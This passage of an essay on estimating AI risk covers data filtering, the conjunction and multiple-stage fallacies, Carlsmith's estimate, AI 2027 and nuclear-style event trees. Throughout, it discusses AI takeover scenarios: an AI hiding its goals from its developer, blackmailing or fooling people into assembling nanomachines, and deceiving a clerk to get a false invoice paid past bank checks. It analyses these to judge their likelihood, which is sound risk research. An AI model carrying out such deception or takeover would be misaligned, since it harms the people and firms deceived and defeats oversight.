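The Remote Labor Index doesn't test this knowledge of the workplace. The professionals who supplied the projects also supplied briefs with enough information to complete them, and Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves talking to the client or being part of a team. An agent never has to find out that the client hates green or that only one person in accounts answers email. The rise from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent is strong evidence of growing skill, but we can learn little from it about how an AI would cope in a job where many of the instructions are unwritten and known only to colleagues.

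### Leaving something out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to make language models ignorant of an area of biology that someone might misuse to make weapons.

The researchers first searched the training data for documents that contained at least two terms from a list of warning words. In the strictest version, they discarded all of these documents, which made up about 8 per cent of the main stage of training and 9 per cent of a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a small language model checked the flagged documents from the final stage and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training. The researchers then trained models from scratch on the filtered data. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards.

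Testing for ignorance was hard because a model can score above chance on the usual multiple-choice test without knowing the subject. The test has four options per question, and O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest scored 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. They removed questions that models could answer from the options alone, and made another version that didn't show the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance, but they did as well as an unfiltered model on questions about other subjects.

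The gap in the filtered models' knowledge also lasted. The researchers trained the models further on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text they had removed, and the models still had much less knowledge of the subject than an unfiltered one. Earlier methods, which suppress knowledge after a model has acquired it, had failed after less than a tenth as much retraining. O'Brien and colleagues don't claim that filtering would stop a determined opponent. Their own attack took two processors about 17 hours, and someone with that equipment could easily run it for longer. They expect it would be harder to find enough good text on a dangerous subject.

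But the filtered models could still use the information when someone supplied it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with the summary of a particular scientific paper. The filtered models did well when given the summaries. Adding a technique that disrupts a model's internal processing of the forbidden subject prevented this, but no defence the researchers tried held up when they combined the summaries with more training.

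A developer may be able to filter out only some knowledge of people in the same way. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. Earlier researchers who removed offensive text from training data found that their models sometimes became easier to provoke into bad behaviour. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, a developer might be able to remove one firm's staff records, but not an understanding of flattery or embarrassment, which a model can pick up from almost any human writing.

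### Stored knowledge and knowledge an AI can look up

The experiment distinguishes stored knowledge from retrievable knowledge. Stored knowledge is what training has left in the model's parameters. Retrievable knowledge is what an AI can get when it needs it, for instance by searching the web, opening a file or asking someone. O'Brien and colleagues removed the models' stored knowledge of one subject, but the models could still use knowledge of it that they retrieved.

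The knowledge assumption covers both, because it says only that an AI has the knowledge or can get it. Let S mean that the knowledge is stored, and R that the AI can retrieve it in time. The probability of the assumption, K, is then:

P(K) = P(S) + P(not S) × P(R|not S)

Suppose that an AI has a 0.9 chance of having stored some fact, and a 0.8 chance of finding it if it hasn't. P(K), the chance that it has stored the fact or can find it, is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.98. If a filter lowers the chance of storage to 0.1, P(K) falls to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.82. If the developer also cuts the AI off from the web and its users' files, and this lowers the chance of finding the fact to 0.05, P(K) falls to about 0.15. Filtering alone has little effect in this invented example because the AI can look up what it doesn't remember.

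A story should treat stored and retrievable knowledge differently. An AI can use stored knowledge offline, instantly and without leaving a trace, but that knowledge may be out of date. To retrieve something, it needs a source, time, and either permission or a way around the lack of it. The search may also appear in a log that somebody reads, so an AI that has to look things up gives its opponents some chances to notice.

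Retrieval also depends on what the AI has already stored. The filtered models could use the scientific summaries because they could still read English and knew some general biology. A language model has already stored most of what it knows about how people behave, but it has to look up most of what it needs to know about this clerk.

### How much is left to assume

An author writing about a general-purpose language model can now cite test results as evidence that it knows recorded facts and has many skills. Where P(K) is close to 1, assuming the knowledge can inflate the risk estimate only slightly, by a factor of at most 1/P(K). The author still has to justify assuming skills that the tests don't cover, such as a feel for laboratory work.

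Researchers have shown that models can forecast people's average responses and win arguments in short text conversations. This is much stronger evidence for a scenario in which an AI tries a fraud on thousands of strangers than for one in which it must keep up a friendship for a year while hiding its aims. If a scenario depends on the AI knowing about a particular person, its author still has to say where the AI got that information, which is easier for a programmer with ten years of forum posts than for a clerk who has posted little online.

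None of these results applies to a narrow system such as AlphaZero, so an author whose scenario needs such a system to understand people still has to explain how it learned about them. The author could suppose that it is connected to a language model, but that adds a step that the people who run the system might notice or prevent.

Even complete knowledge of someone doesn't amount to control. This section bears mainly on P(K). The probability of harm once the AI has the knowledge, P(H|K), needs a separate argument. An AI might know the clerk as well as her husband does and persuade her that the false invoice is genuine, but the firm still keeps its money if the bank requires a second signature from a director who can't be reached.

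## Whether missing steps make a scenario uninformative

An author can give an AI all the knowledge it needs and still not explain how the AI causes harm. How much such a gap weakens the scenario depends on what the author left out, though critics often say that any gap of this kind makes a scenario uninformative.

### Two complaints from 2014

In a comment under *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, Lumifer complained that Grace was asking for scary stories. Lumifer thought an analysis had to start with a couple of pages on the technology available, the computing and energy the AI needs, and its motives. Otherwise it was "just an underpants gnomes kind of a story", a reference to the gnomes in the cartoon *South Park*, whose business plan goes from collecting underpants to making a profit with only a question mark in between.

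Lumifer's complaint shows that readers can't estimate how likely the harm is, because the unstated conditions might make it easy or impossible to cause. An AI that takes over by commanding robots, for example, would have had few to command in 2014 and might have many in 2060. But the missing steps are not evidence that AI is safe.

Stating the technology also gives people something to check. Another participant, leplen, doubted that an AI could quickly read the internet. By leplen's figures, downloading just the data that mobile phones carried in 2007 would take 2,200 years at one gigabyte per second. But an AI can learn a lot from much less data. Meta trained its Llama 3 language models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. At roughly four bytes per token, that is 60,000 gigabytes, which would take about 17 hours to download at the same speed.

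The other complaint was a parody set in 1920, in which an AI earns money by doing arithmetic over the telephone. No human with a slide rule can compete, so the AI does the calculations for all the big companies and takes over the world. In reality, arithmetic became almost free, and nobody used it to take over the world because everyone could buy a calculator.

The parody shows that an author has to compare the AI with a world that has the same technology. If engineers can build a machine that calculates this well, the AI's rivals can probably have one too. A head start could still be valuable, since a company with the only computer on Earth might have done very well for a few years. But the 1920 writer would have needed to explain why nobody else had the machine and how it went from doing companies' accounts to ruling the companies.

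XiXiDu, who found the whole exercise ridiculous, asked whether the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, could carry out the proposed plans. It already had thousands of clever staff, enormous computing power and secret ways into other people's systems. If the NSA couldn't take over the world, XiXiDu asked, what would an AI add? One reply was that the NSA can't multiply its staff by taking over computers, and that its staff would refuse to stray too far from its mission. Both points are reasonable, but they add steps to the scenario, which now needs an AI that can copy itself and copies that obey.

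### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Authors who leave out an AI's plan usually appeal to Yudkowsky's idea of Vingean uncertainty. A spectator who can't predict a strong chess program's moves can still be almost certain that it will beat an amateur. Anyone who could predict the moves would play as well as the program.

Chess ratings show that this kind of prediction can be precise. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, that player's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is:

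E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

In chess, a lead of 400 Elo points gives an expected score of 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. The Elo formula doesn't include openings or tactics. A forecast can therefore be very accurate without specifying any steps, though this depends on several features of chess.

The rules of chess are fixed and both players know them, but nobody has a complete list of the actions possible in the wider world. This may help an AI, which could find one that people hadn't considered. It also leaves people unsure how much skill can achieve. In noughts and crosses, even the most intelligent player can't beat a competent child, because correct play by both sides always ends in a draw. Skill may make a large difference when persuading a clerk or breaking into a computer, as it does in chess, but little difference when waiting for cells to grow in a laboratory.

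The spectator also knows that the program is trying to win. Predicting that an AI will get what it wants is a prediction of harm only if the AI wants something harmful, and that it does needs a separate argument.

A rating summarises many past games, and without them the spectator would have no D to put into the formula. But nobody has any such record of AIs competing with humanity for control of the world. There are records of smaller contests, such as the text debates in which Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI beat champion debaters, but these support a prediction about the next text debate much better than a prediction about a war.

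Finally, an amateur losing at chess can't add a second queen, bring in another program to help or switch the opponent off. People facing a dangerous AI might do all of these things in some form, although the AI might also gain resources by copying itself or earning money. The starting position matters too, because a program with only its king left cannot win, however well it plays. An AI would begin with no army, but its owners might already have connected it to their email and bank accounts.

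A chess program can see every piece, so nobody needs to explain how it found the opponent's queen. A clerk's habit of phoning her manager about new suppliers is more like a hidden piece, which an AI would have to discover. The chess analogy therefore can't support the knowledge assumption, because the chess program already has all the relevant knowledge.

If an AI has harmful aims, knows enough, has the means to get started and is much better than people at a contest that rewards skill, then the fact that people can't describe its plan is no reason to feel safe. This claim doesn't establish how likely those conditions are.

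### Which omissions matter

One way to judge an omission is to imagine the missing piece going wrong, and ask what happens to the rest of the story.

Grace's post quoted a story by Yudkowsky that makes a good test. An AI learns to design proteins that do whatever it wants. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make them to order, and finds someone it can pay, blackmail or fool into mixing the contents of the vials that arrive. The mixture forms a primitive molecular-scale machine, which builds better machines until the AI has advanced nanotechnology.

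In the story, FedEx delivers the vials. Yudkowsky could have left out the company's name, because the outcome would be the same with any courier.

The story leaves out who mixes the contents. Somebody has to, but many people could do it, so if the first person gets suspicious, the AI can try another. An author can leave such a step vague after showing that there are plenty of alternatives and that they won't all fail for the same reason.

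The scenario fails if the proteins don't assemble into a machine that follows instructions, no matter how many people are willing to mix them. An author who doesn't explain this step has left out the argument for the scenario. Yudkowsky named it, and the story describes roughly what the machine would do, but a reader who doubts that anyone could design the machine without years of failed experiments is objecting to the right step.

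How much the knowledge assumption matters depends on the scenario. Suppose an AI wants to get a false invoice paid. If it can try ten thousand firms, its knowledge of any particular clerk matters little. If only one firm has the money, the AI needs to learn about the staff or find a substitute for that step, and it might use emails, a talkative colleague or a bribe. If the payment needs the approval of one director who talks to nobody and leaves no records, the whole plan may depend on knowledge the AI can't get.

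An informal Twitter poll in 2023 divided a takeover by a hostile superintelligence into ten steps, from earning money to killing everyone. The most contested step was preventing other superintelligences from existing, where 48.6 per cent of respondents expected the AI to fail and 43.7 per cent expected it to succeed. The poll's author agreed that this was the crux, since rival AIs could fight back. Someone who explains in detail how the AI makes its first million dollars, but doesn't mention its rivals, has left out the crucial step and described one that the AI could complete in many other ways.

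### Disputed omissions

A critic of takeover stories by Cotra, Karnofsky and Yudkowsky thought all three authors said too little about how an AI would speed up science, build new weapons and manipulate large numbers of people.

On weapons, the critic pointed out that the F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to large-scale production, and expected even a very capable AI to need years to design and build a working nanofactory. Large military projects are also slow for political reasons, so the comparison may exaggerate the delay. But even in faster projects, most of the time goes to work that intelligence alone doesn't speed up. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and then needed eleven months of testing and manufacturing before American regulators authorised it. An AI that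 didn't care about safety could skip some of the testing, though it would still have reason to check that its weapon worked. The objection is strong against a story in which new technology arrives within weeks. It is weaker against Karnofsky's story about hundreds of millions of human-level AIs, which allows more time and more ways to succeed.

The critic's point about manipulation bears directly on the knowledge assumption. The critic said that many authors define an advanced AI as socially skilled without explaining why social skill would come with a talent for solving problems or how anyone would train it. Developers have since partly answered this by training AIs on human writing, and the resulting models argue very well. The critic also doubted that an AI could use text or video to win the kind of loyalty that Napoleon won, and a fourteen-minute policy debate is poor evidence on whether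 it could.

A 2025 dispute shows how hard it can be to agree on whether an omission matters. MIRI's article *The Problem* summarized its case that superhuman AI would probably be catastrophic. One critic objected that the article went straight from today's AI to AI far beyond human ability. The critic argued that if AIs of roughly human ability exist for several years first, people could study them and use them for safety work. The critic thought that three such years would make a takeover about three times less likely, and that the article should have discussed this period even if MIRI thought it wouldn't help.

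Defenders replied that the conclusion was the same however slowly AI improves, because at some point people must rely on safety methods tested only on systems too weak to take over. They therefore considered the speed of progress a detail, while the critic thought it changed the probability by a factor of three, which would make it one of the most important facts in the story. An author in this position could give separate estimates for fast and slow progress, so that readers who disagree about the speed can still use the rest of the argument.

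### Why detail persuades

Filling in steps has a cost. The probability that two things both happen can't be higher than the probability of either one:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

People often judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone, which Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called the conjunction fallacy. They described a woman named Linda, who was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, had studied philosophy, and as a student had cared deeply about discrimination. They then asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, 85 per cent chose the second answer.

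They found the same thing in forecasts. In 1982, one group of students estimated the chance that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people the following year. Another group estimated the chance that an earthquake in California would cause a flood that deadly. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 2.2 per cent for the flood and 3.1 per cent for the earthquake and flood together.

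Experts did no better in a similar test at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, where most of the 115 participants were professional analysts. One group gave a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983 an average probability of 0.14 per cent. Another group gave a Russian invasion of Poland followed by such a break an average of 0.47 per cent, more than three times as high, although the two events together cannot be more likely than the break alone.

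An added detail seems to persuade people in large part because it is a plausible cause of the outcome. When the researchers asked about a man chosen at random from a health survey, 58 per cent of students thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. The figure fell to 29 per cent when the question was about one man having had a heart attack and a different, unrelated man being over 55. Nearly all the steps in a risk scenario are plausible causes of this kind.

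Later experiments suggest that people can resist the fallacy. Charness, Karni and Levin (2009), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, found that significantly fewer people made the mistake about Linda when they had a small incentive to answer correctly, and far fewer when they could discuss it in pairs or, especially, threes. A committee with something at stake may therefore do better than a lone reader. But the Linda problem is simpler than a forecast, where people have to notice that a long, sensible story is a special case of a short one.

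A critic who demands the missing steps may get a scenario that is more convincing but less likely to come true as written. This is a reason not to judge a scenario's probability by its coherence. Detail can still be useful, because Tversky and Kahneman thought that scenarios could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and set bounds on its probability, all of which are useful to someone preparing a defence.

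An author can reduce the error in a scenario's estimated probability by estimating the general step instead of the example that illustrates it. "The AI reads the clerk's emails using a password she left on a sticky note" may have a probability of 0.01, while "the AI gets access to the clerk's emails" may have a probability of 0.3. A critic who asks for an example of the general step, is given the sticky note one, and then multiplies by 0.01 instead of 0.3 makes the scenario look thirty times less likely than it is.

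### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability of general steps in this way. He asked how likely it was that power-seeking AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and gave each step a probability assuming that all the earlier ones had happened.

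| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People become able to build the relevant kind of AI at a feasible cost | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Building a version that won't seek power is much harder than building one that will but still looks attractive to use | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Some of these AIs seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 0.65 | 0.14 |
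| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 0.40 | 0.054 |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.051 |

The result is about 5 per cent. Carlsmith called his numbers unstable, and his overall estimate varied from about 1 to 10 per cent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. Using the lowest and highest figures he found reasonable for each step gave a range of about 1 to 40 per cent. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. Modest revisions could produce a change of that size, since adding 0.1 to each of the first five probabilities raises the product to 12 per cent.

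Carlsmith's six steps do not include the AI learning how people think. His definition of the relevant kind of AI already assumes much of this knowledge. The AI must outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, political strategy, hacking or persuasion. It must make plans using a model of the world. It must also have what he called strategic awareness, which means that its model represents fairly accurately what would happen if it gained power over people. As a rough test, it should be no worse than a person at working out what would happen if it resisted being switched off.

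A reader who doubts that an AI will understand people should therefore lower the first number, 0.65. Changing it to 0.1 and keeping the others the same reduces the result to 0.8 per cent. But a reader who becomes completely certain of the first step gets only 7.9 per cent, because the other five still have to happen. Evidence that AIs understand people can't strengthen this argument much by itself, and it covers only part of the definition, since the AI also has to use what it knows when it makes plans.

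An AI could meet the definition by excelling at engineering, even if it were only mediocre at persuasion and knew nothing about any particular firm or government. If it needs such knowledge to cause a trillion dollars of damage or to disempower humanity, the difficulty of getting it belongs in the fourth and fifth probabilities, along with everything else that could go wrong for the AI. A critic could fairly ask for a separate estimate of that difficulty.

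### Long chains

Breaking an event into steps can also make it look much less likely than it is. Yudkowsky's example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave each a 50 per cent chance, and multiplied them to put Trump's overall chances at about 2 per cent. By March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. By Silver's method he should then have had a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave him 74 per cent, and he went on to win the nomination.

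One surprising result doesn't refute a forecast of 2 per cent, because events with that probability should happen one time in fifty. The gap between 25 and 74 is more informative. Each victory was evidence that Trump was a stronger candidate than Silver had thought, which made the next victory more likely.

The same can happen in a risk scenario. Suppose an AI has to get past six safeguards, and it is equally likely that the people running them are careful or careless. If they are careful, each safeguard fails with probability 0.2, and if they are careless, with probability 0.8. The average is 0.5, so someone who treats the safeguards as independent gets 0.5⁶, or 1.6 per cent. The correct figure is:

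0.5 × 0.8⁶ + 0.5 × 0.2⁶ ≈ 0.13

The real risk is therefore about eight times higher. Once four safeguards have failed, the people are almost certainly careless, so the chance that the last two both fail is 64 per cent instead of 25.

Yudkowsky named two other errors. People forget there may be more than one way to reach a stage, and they avoid assigning extreme probabilities, so a sceptic can make anything look unlikely by listing enough stages. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on the explanatory site Arbital, adds that readers who have heard of the conjunction fallacy may find such a list especially persuasive.

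One of the estimates Yudkowsky criticized was Jeff Kaufman's, of the chance that cryonics (freezing people who have died in the hope of reviving them) will work. Kaufman defended the method, saying that his probabilities already took the earlier steps into account and that he had left out other routes because he thought one was far more likely than the rest. He also wanted more examples of how well such estimates perform before anyone called the method a fallacy. That seems fair, since multiplying conditional probabilities is correct and the errors come from choosing the wrong probabilities.

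Carlsmith knew about these problems. He made each probability conditional on the earlier steps, and described his total as a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen without all six steps. He also tried a version with three steps, 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20, which gives 4.6 per cent. This is a weak check on the six-step version because he deliberately kept the two consistent. But he pointed out that using fewer steps can also mislead, because a premise that seems simple can contain several claims that all have to be true.

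### Many routes

Someone could also start from the good outcome and ask what has to go right. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* suggests that listing the steps toward catastrophe may lead readers to underestimate the risk. It mentions a similar concern from Nate Soares of MIRI, who thought it might be more natural to consider the different ways things could go wrong.

If harm can come about by several independent routes, people avoid it only if every route fails. Route number i fails with probability 1 − pᵢ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

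P(H) = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

The symbol ∏ means "multiply together for every route". If five independent routes each have a 0.1 chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent, even though each is unlikely on its own.

The formula is only right if the routes are independent, and in AI scenarios they often depend on the same thing. Suppose all five routes require the AI to understand people, that it has a 0.2 chance of doing so, and that each route then has a 0.5 chance of working. Each route still has an overall probability of 0.1. But there is a 0.8 chance that the AI lacks this understanding and every route fails, so the probability that at least one works is 0.2 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or 19 per cent. Fraud, blackmail, false friendship, political manipulation and starting a cult all require this one ability, so however many such routes an author lists, the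 total cannot exceed the probability that the AI has it.

Small errors also add up when an author combines alternative routes. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* compares this with the mistake of multiplying too many stages. An alarmed author can inflate a probability by adding routes, just as a sceptic can shrink one by adding stages. If twenty independent routes each have a true probability of 0.02, the chance that at least one happens is 33 per cent. An author who rounds each probability up to 0.05 gets 64 per cent.

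Respondents to the Twitter poll seem to have treated the steps as closely connected. Overall, 34.1 per cent thought the AI would probably succeed, far more than the product of their answers for the ten steps. Mostly the same people doubted each of the later steps, which suggests that they were answering one broad question about how powerful such an AI would be.

### A scenario with its steps filled in

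Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has suggested some reasons why detailed scenarios are rare. Anything concrete is almost certain to be wrong, and an expert who notices an obvious mistake may use it to dismiss the author's whole view. The work is slow and hard, and it isn't clear what anyone would do with the result. Many of the people most interested in the future of AI also expect progress to be so fast that there isn't much of a story to tell. If Christiano is right, the lack of detail is only weak evidence that nobody could supply it, and it isn't evidence that the missing steps would work.

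The best-known exception is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AIs first assist with its research and then take over most of it. One AI develops aims the company didn't intend and hides them. In one ending, the company slows down and regains control, and in the other it races on and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. To support the story, the group published separate forecasts of computing power, the speed of progress, security and the goals an AI might develop.

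In the scenario, the AI also has a plausible way to know about the organisation it deceives, because it works there. An author who has an outside AI deceive the same organisation would have more to explain.

A leading criticism came from titotal, the physicist who had challenged Yudkowsky's claim about the falling apple. It concerned the model behind the dates. The forecasters measured progress by the length of task that an AI can complete, using the time a person would need. In one version of the model, each doubling of that length takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, the time for infinitely many is:

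T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10T

If T is five months, the model therefore predicts infinite ability within 50 months, wherever the AI starts. An AI that needs ten doublings to reach some goal gets there in about 33 months. An AI that starts with a sixty-fourth of the first one's ability needs sixteen doublings, but arrives only eight months later. With a constant doubling time, it would arrive 30 months later. titotal argued that the forecasters had not justified a curve that made present ability matter so little. The forecasters accepted some of the criticism and later published a revised model.

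This is a serious objection to the date but a much weaker one to the rest of the story. An AI that takes over its company's research in 2032 could deceive the company in the same way, though people would have had five more years to prepare. titotal could make the objection only because the forecasters had published the equations for their curve, rather than just writing that AI would become superhuman "before long".

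## Risk assessment before there is a record of accidents

titotal could check the curve behind *AI 2027* because its authors had published it, but nobody could compare the forecast with past takeovers, since there are none. Engineers faced a milder version of this problem in the early 1970s. They wanted to know how likely a nuclear reactor's core was to overheat and melt, and no commercial reactor of the usual type had done so. They used probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which breaks an accident into events, gives each a probability and combines them.

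### How the method works

An analyst begins by listing initiating events, the faults that could start an accident, such as a break in a pipe that carries cooling water to a reactor. The analyst then draws an event tree, which branches wherever something can go right or wrong. After the pipe breaks, the emergency cooling may start or fail. If it fails, the building around the reactor may hold the radioactive material in or let it out. Each path through the tree is a possible accident, and its probability is the product of the probabilities along it, each conditional on what has already happened. Carlsmith's six-step estimate has the form of a single path.

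Reactors rarely need emergency cooling, so there is little record of how often it fails. The analyst therefore draws a fault tree, which works backward from a failure to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Suppose the cooling fails if both of its pumps fail or if a valve sticks. With invented probabilities of 0.01 for each pump and 0.001 for the valve:

P(cooling fails) ≈ 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.0011

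Factories have used pumps and valves for decades, so engineers know how often they fail. An analyst can use these failure rates to estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened.

Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 assumes that the pumps fail independently. If both get their power from one cable, and the cable fails with probability 0.002, the probability of losing both rises to about 0.0021, most of it from the cable. A third pump on the same cable would hardly help. Engineers call the loss of several components to a single fault a common-cause failure.

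The analyst also has to allow for whatever is missing from the trees, and no formula does this. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) accepted that no tree can be complete, and asked instead for reasonable assurance that the omissions add little to the risk. One source of assurance is the record of minor incidents, because if the trees leave out something important, operators should eventually see near misses that don't fit any branch.

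### The Reactor Safety Study

*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes two earlier estimates of the chance of a major reactor accident. Both were made in the 1960s for the US Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted nuclear power as well as regulating it. One put the chance at no more than 1 in 500 for each year a reactor ran. The other put it between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion. The commission's staff considered both estimates useless.

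In 1972 the commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to try again with fault trees and event trees. Its leaders hoped he would reassure the public. In May 1973, before he had done much work on the trees, Rasmussen gave them a rough figure of one in a million for a meltdown with serious effects on health. Experts had repeated this number since the 1950s. But when his team worked through the trees, they put the overall probability of an accident at about 1 in 17,000 per reactor per year. They also found that most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and common-cause failures, not from the huge ruptures designers had worried about.

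The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over as regulator, asked Lewis and colleagues to review the study. The group, which included both critics and defenders of the study, thought the method was sound and a major advance. They could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that Rasmussen's team, which thought its result was accurate to within a factor of five, had understated the uncertainty. In an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but that there was no way to measure whether they were.

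The reviewers' best example concerns control rods, which shut a reactor down. Rasmussen's team wanted the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail to go in. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. If rods fail independently, all three fail with probability 10⁻¹². If one failure in a hundred comes from a cause that disables every rod, the probability is about 10⁻⁶. The team did not know which was closer to the truth, so it took the geometric mean:

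√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

An ordinary average of the same two numbers gives 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". They preferred to state a range when there was too little evidence for a single number. They did not object to expert judgment itself, and pointed out that racecourse odds are a matter of opinion but match the results well over time. They wanted authors to label such judgments clearly and to take extra care where nobody had any relevant experience.

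In response, the NRC said it no longer considered the study's overall figure reliable, according to WISE International, an anti-nuclear group that quotes the statement. Defenders of the study agreed with some of the criticism. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* estimated that the study's average risk was 12 times too high, but also that its margins of error were 13 times too narrow. *WASH-1400* (1981), which compared the predictions with operating experience, took up a milder industry view that the study had perhaps understated the uncertainty, but not necessarily by much.

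### What later experience showed

In March 1979, six months after the review, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. Cooling water leaked out, the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Rasmussen's team had named small leaks and human error as important sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was not giving these risks enough attention. The team had therefore been able to use its trees to identify what to fix, even though experts still disagreed about the overall risk estimate. The NRC now uses PRA widely, alongside engineering judgment.

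The estimate is still hard to check. American commercial reactors have now run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years, with one melted core of the kind the study covered. If the true probability is 1 in 17,000 per reactor-year, there was about a 25 per cent chance of at least one such accident in that time. The record is consistent with the estimate, but also with one several times higher.

The reviewers were right to worry about common causes. In 2011 a tsunami flooded the backup generators at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and three cores melted. If each of those reactors had an independent 1 in 17,000 chance of melting in a given year, the chance of all three melting in the same year would be about 1 in 5 trillion.

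After the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission of inquiry, asked how likely a flight was to end in disaster. Answers ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. The managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expect to lose only one.

NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003. If the risk on each flight was 1 in 100, the chance of losing at least two was about 39 per cent. If it was 1 in 100,000, the chance was about one in a million. The engineers' estimate of about 1 in 100 was therefore much closer. *Challenger* broke up on the 25th flight, so they had little shuttle history to go on, but they could draw on the record of earlier rockets, which had failed 121 times in nearly 2,900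 flights.

### Putting the AI's knowledge on the tree

An author can treat the knowledge assumption as a branch of an event tree, with its own probability. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance in a given year that an AI working for a firm tries to get a false invoice paid. The AI may or may not find out enough about the clerk who approves invoices. The clerk may approve or refuse the invoice, and if she approves it, the bank may or may not stop the payment. All the numbers in the table are invented.

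| The AI acquires the knowledge | The clerk | The bank | Probability per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (0.3) | Approves (0.5) | Misses it (0.2) | **0.0030** |
| Yes (0.3) | Approves (0.5) | Stops it (0.8) | 0.0120 |
| Yes (0.3) | Refuses (0.5) | – | 0.0150 |
| No (0.7) | Approves (0.05) | Misses it (0.2) | **0.0007** |
| No (0.7) | Approves (0.05) | Stops it (0.8) | 0.0028 |
| No (0.7) | Refuses (0.95) | – | 0.0665 |

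The firm loses money in the two rows in bold, so the risk is 0.0037, or about 1 in 270. An author who assumed that the AI had the knowledge would get 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 1 in 100. The assumption inflates the estimate by a factor of 2.7, which is less than the maximum of 1/0.3, or about 3.3, because the AI sometimes succeeds without the knowledge.

A fault tree can supply the 0.3. Suppose the AI can learn what it needs either by reading the clerk's emails, which works with probability 0.2, or by chatting with her, which works with probability 0.125. If the two are independent, both fail with probability 0.8 × 0.875, or 0.7, so at least one works with probability 0.3. A critic can now dispute something specific, such as how many firms let an AI read everyone's email.

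Knowledge can also be a common cause of failure across several safeguards. Suppose the emails and chats also reveal how the bank checks payments, so that when the AI has this knowledge, the bank misses the false invoice 60 per cent of the time instead of 20. The risk rises from 0.0037 to 0.0097. Multiplying the average failure rates of the safeguards would give only 0.0059. The knowledge branch therefore belongs near the start of the tree, so that the later probabilities can depend on it.

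Unlike a pump, an AI can also look for the weakest point in a system. Suppose a firm has three ways of approving payments, and a false invoice gets through them with probabilities of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.3. An invoice sent through one of them at random has about an 11 per cent chance of success. An AI that knows which is weakest can use that one and has a 30 per cent chance. Failure rates from ordinary accidents will therefore usually underestimate how often a system that chooses its route will succeed.

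### When the analysis itself is wrong

A tree gives the right probability only if its author has drawn it correctly. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what follows for very small risks. Let X be a catastrophe and A the statement that the analysis is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

An analyst calculates only P(X|A), the probability of a catastrophe X if the analysis A is correct. In one example, a report puts this risk at one in a billion. The report looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and gives the catastrophe a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if the report is flawed. The risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong, which is called model uncertainty.

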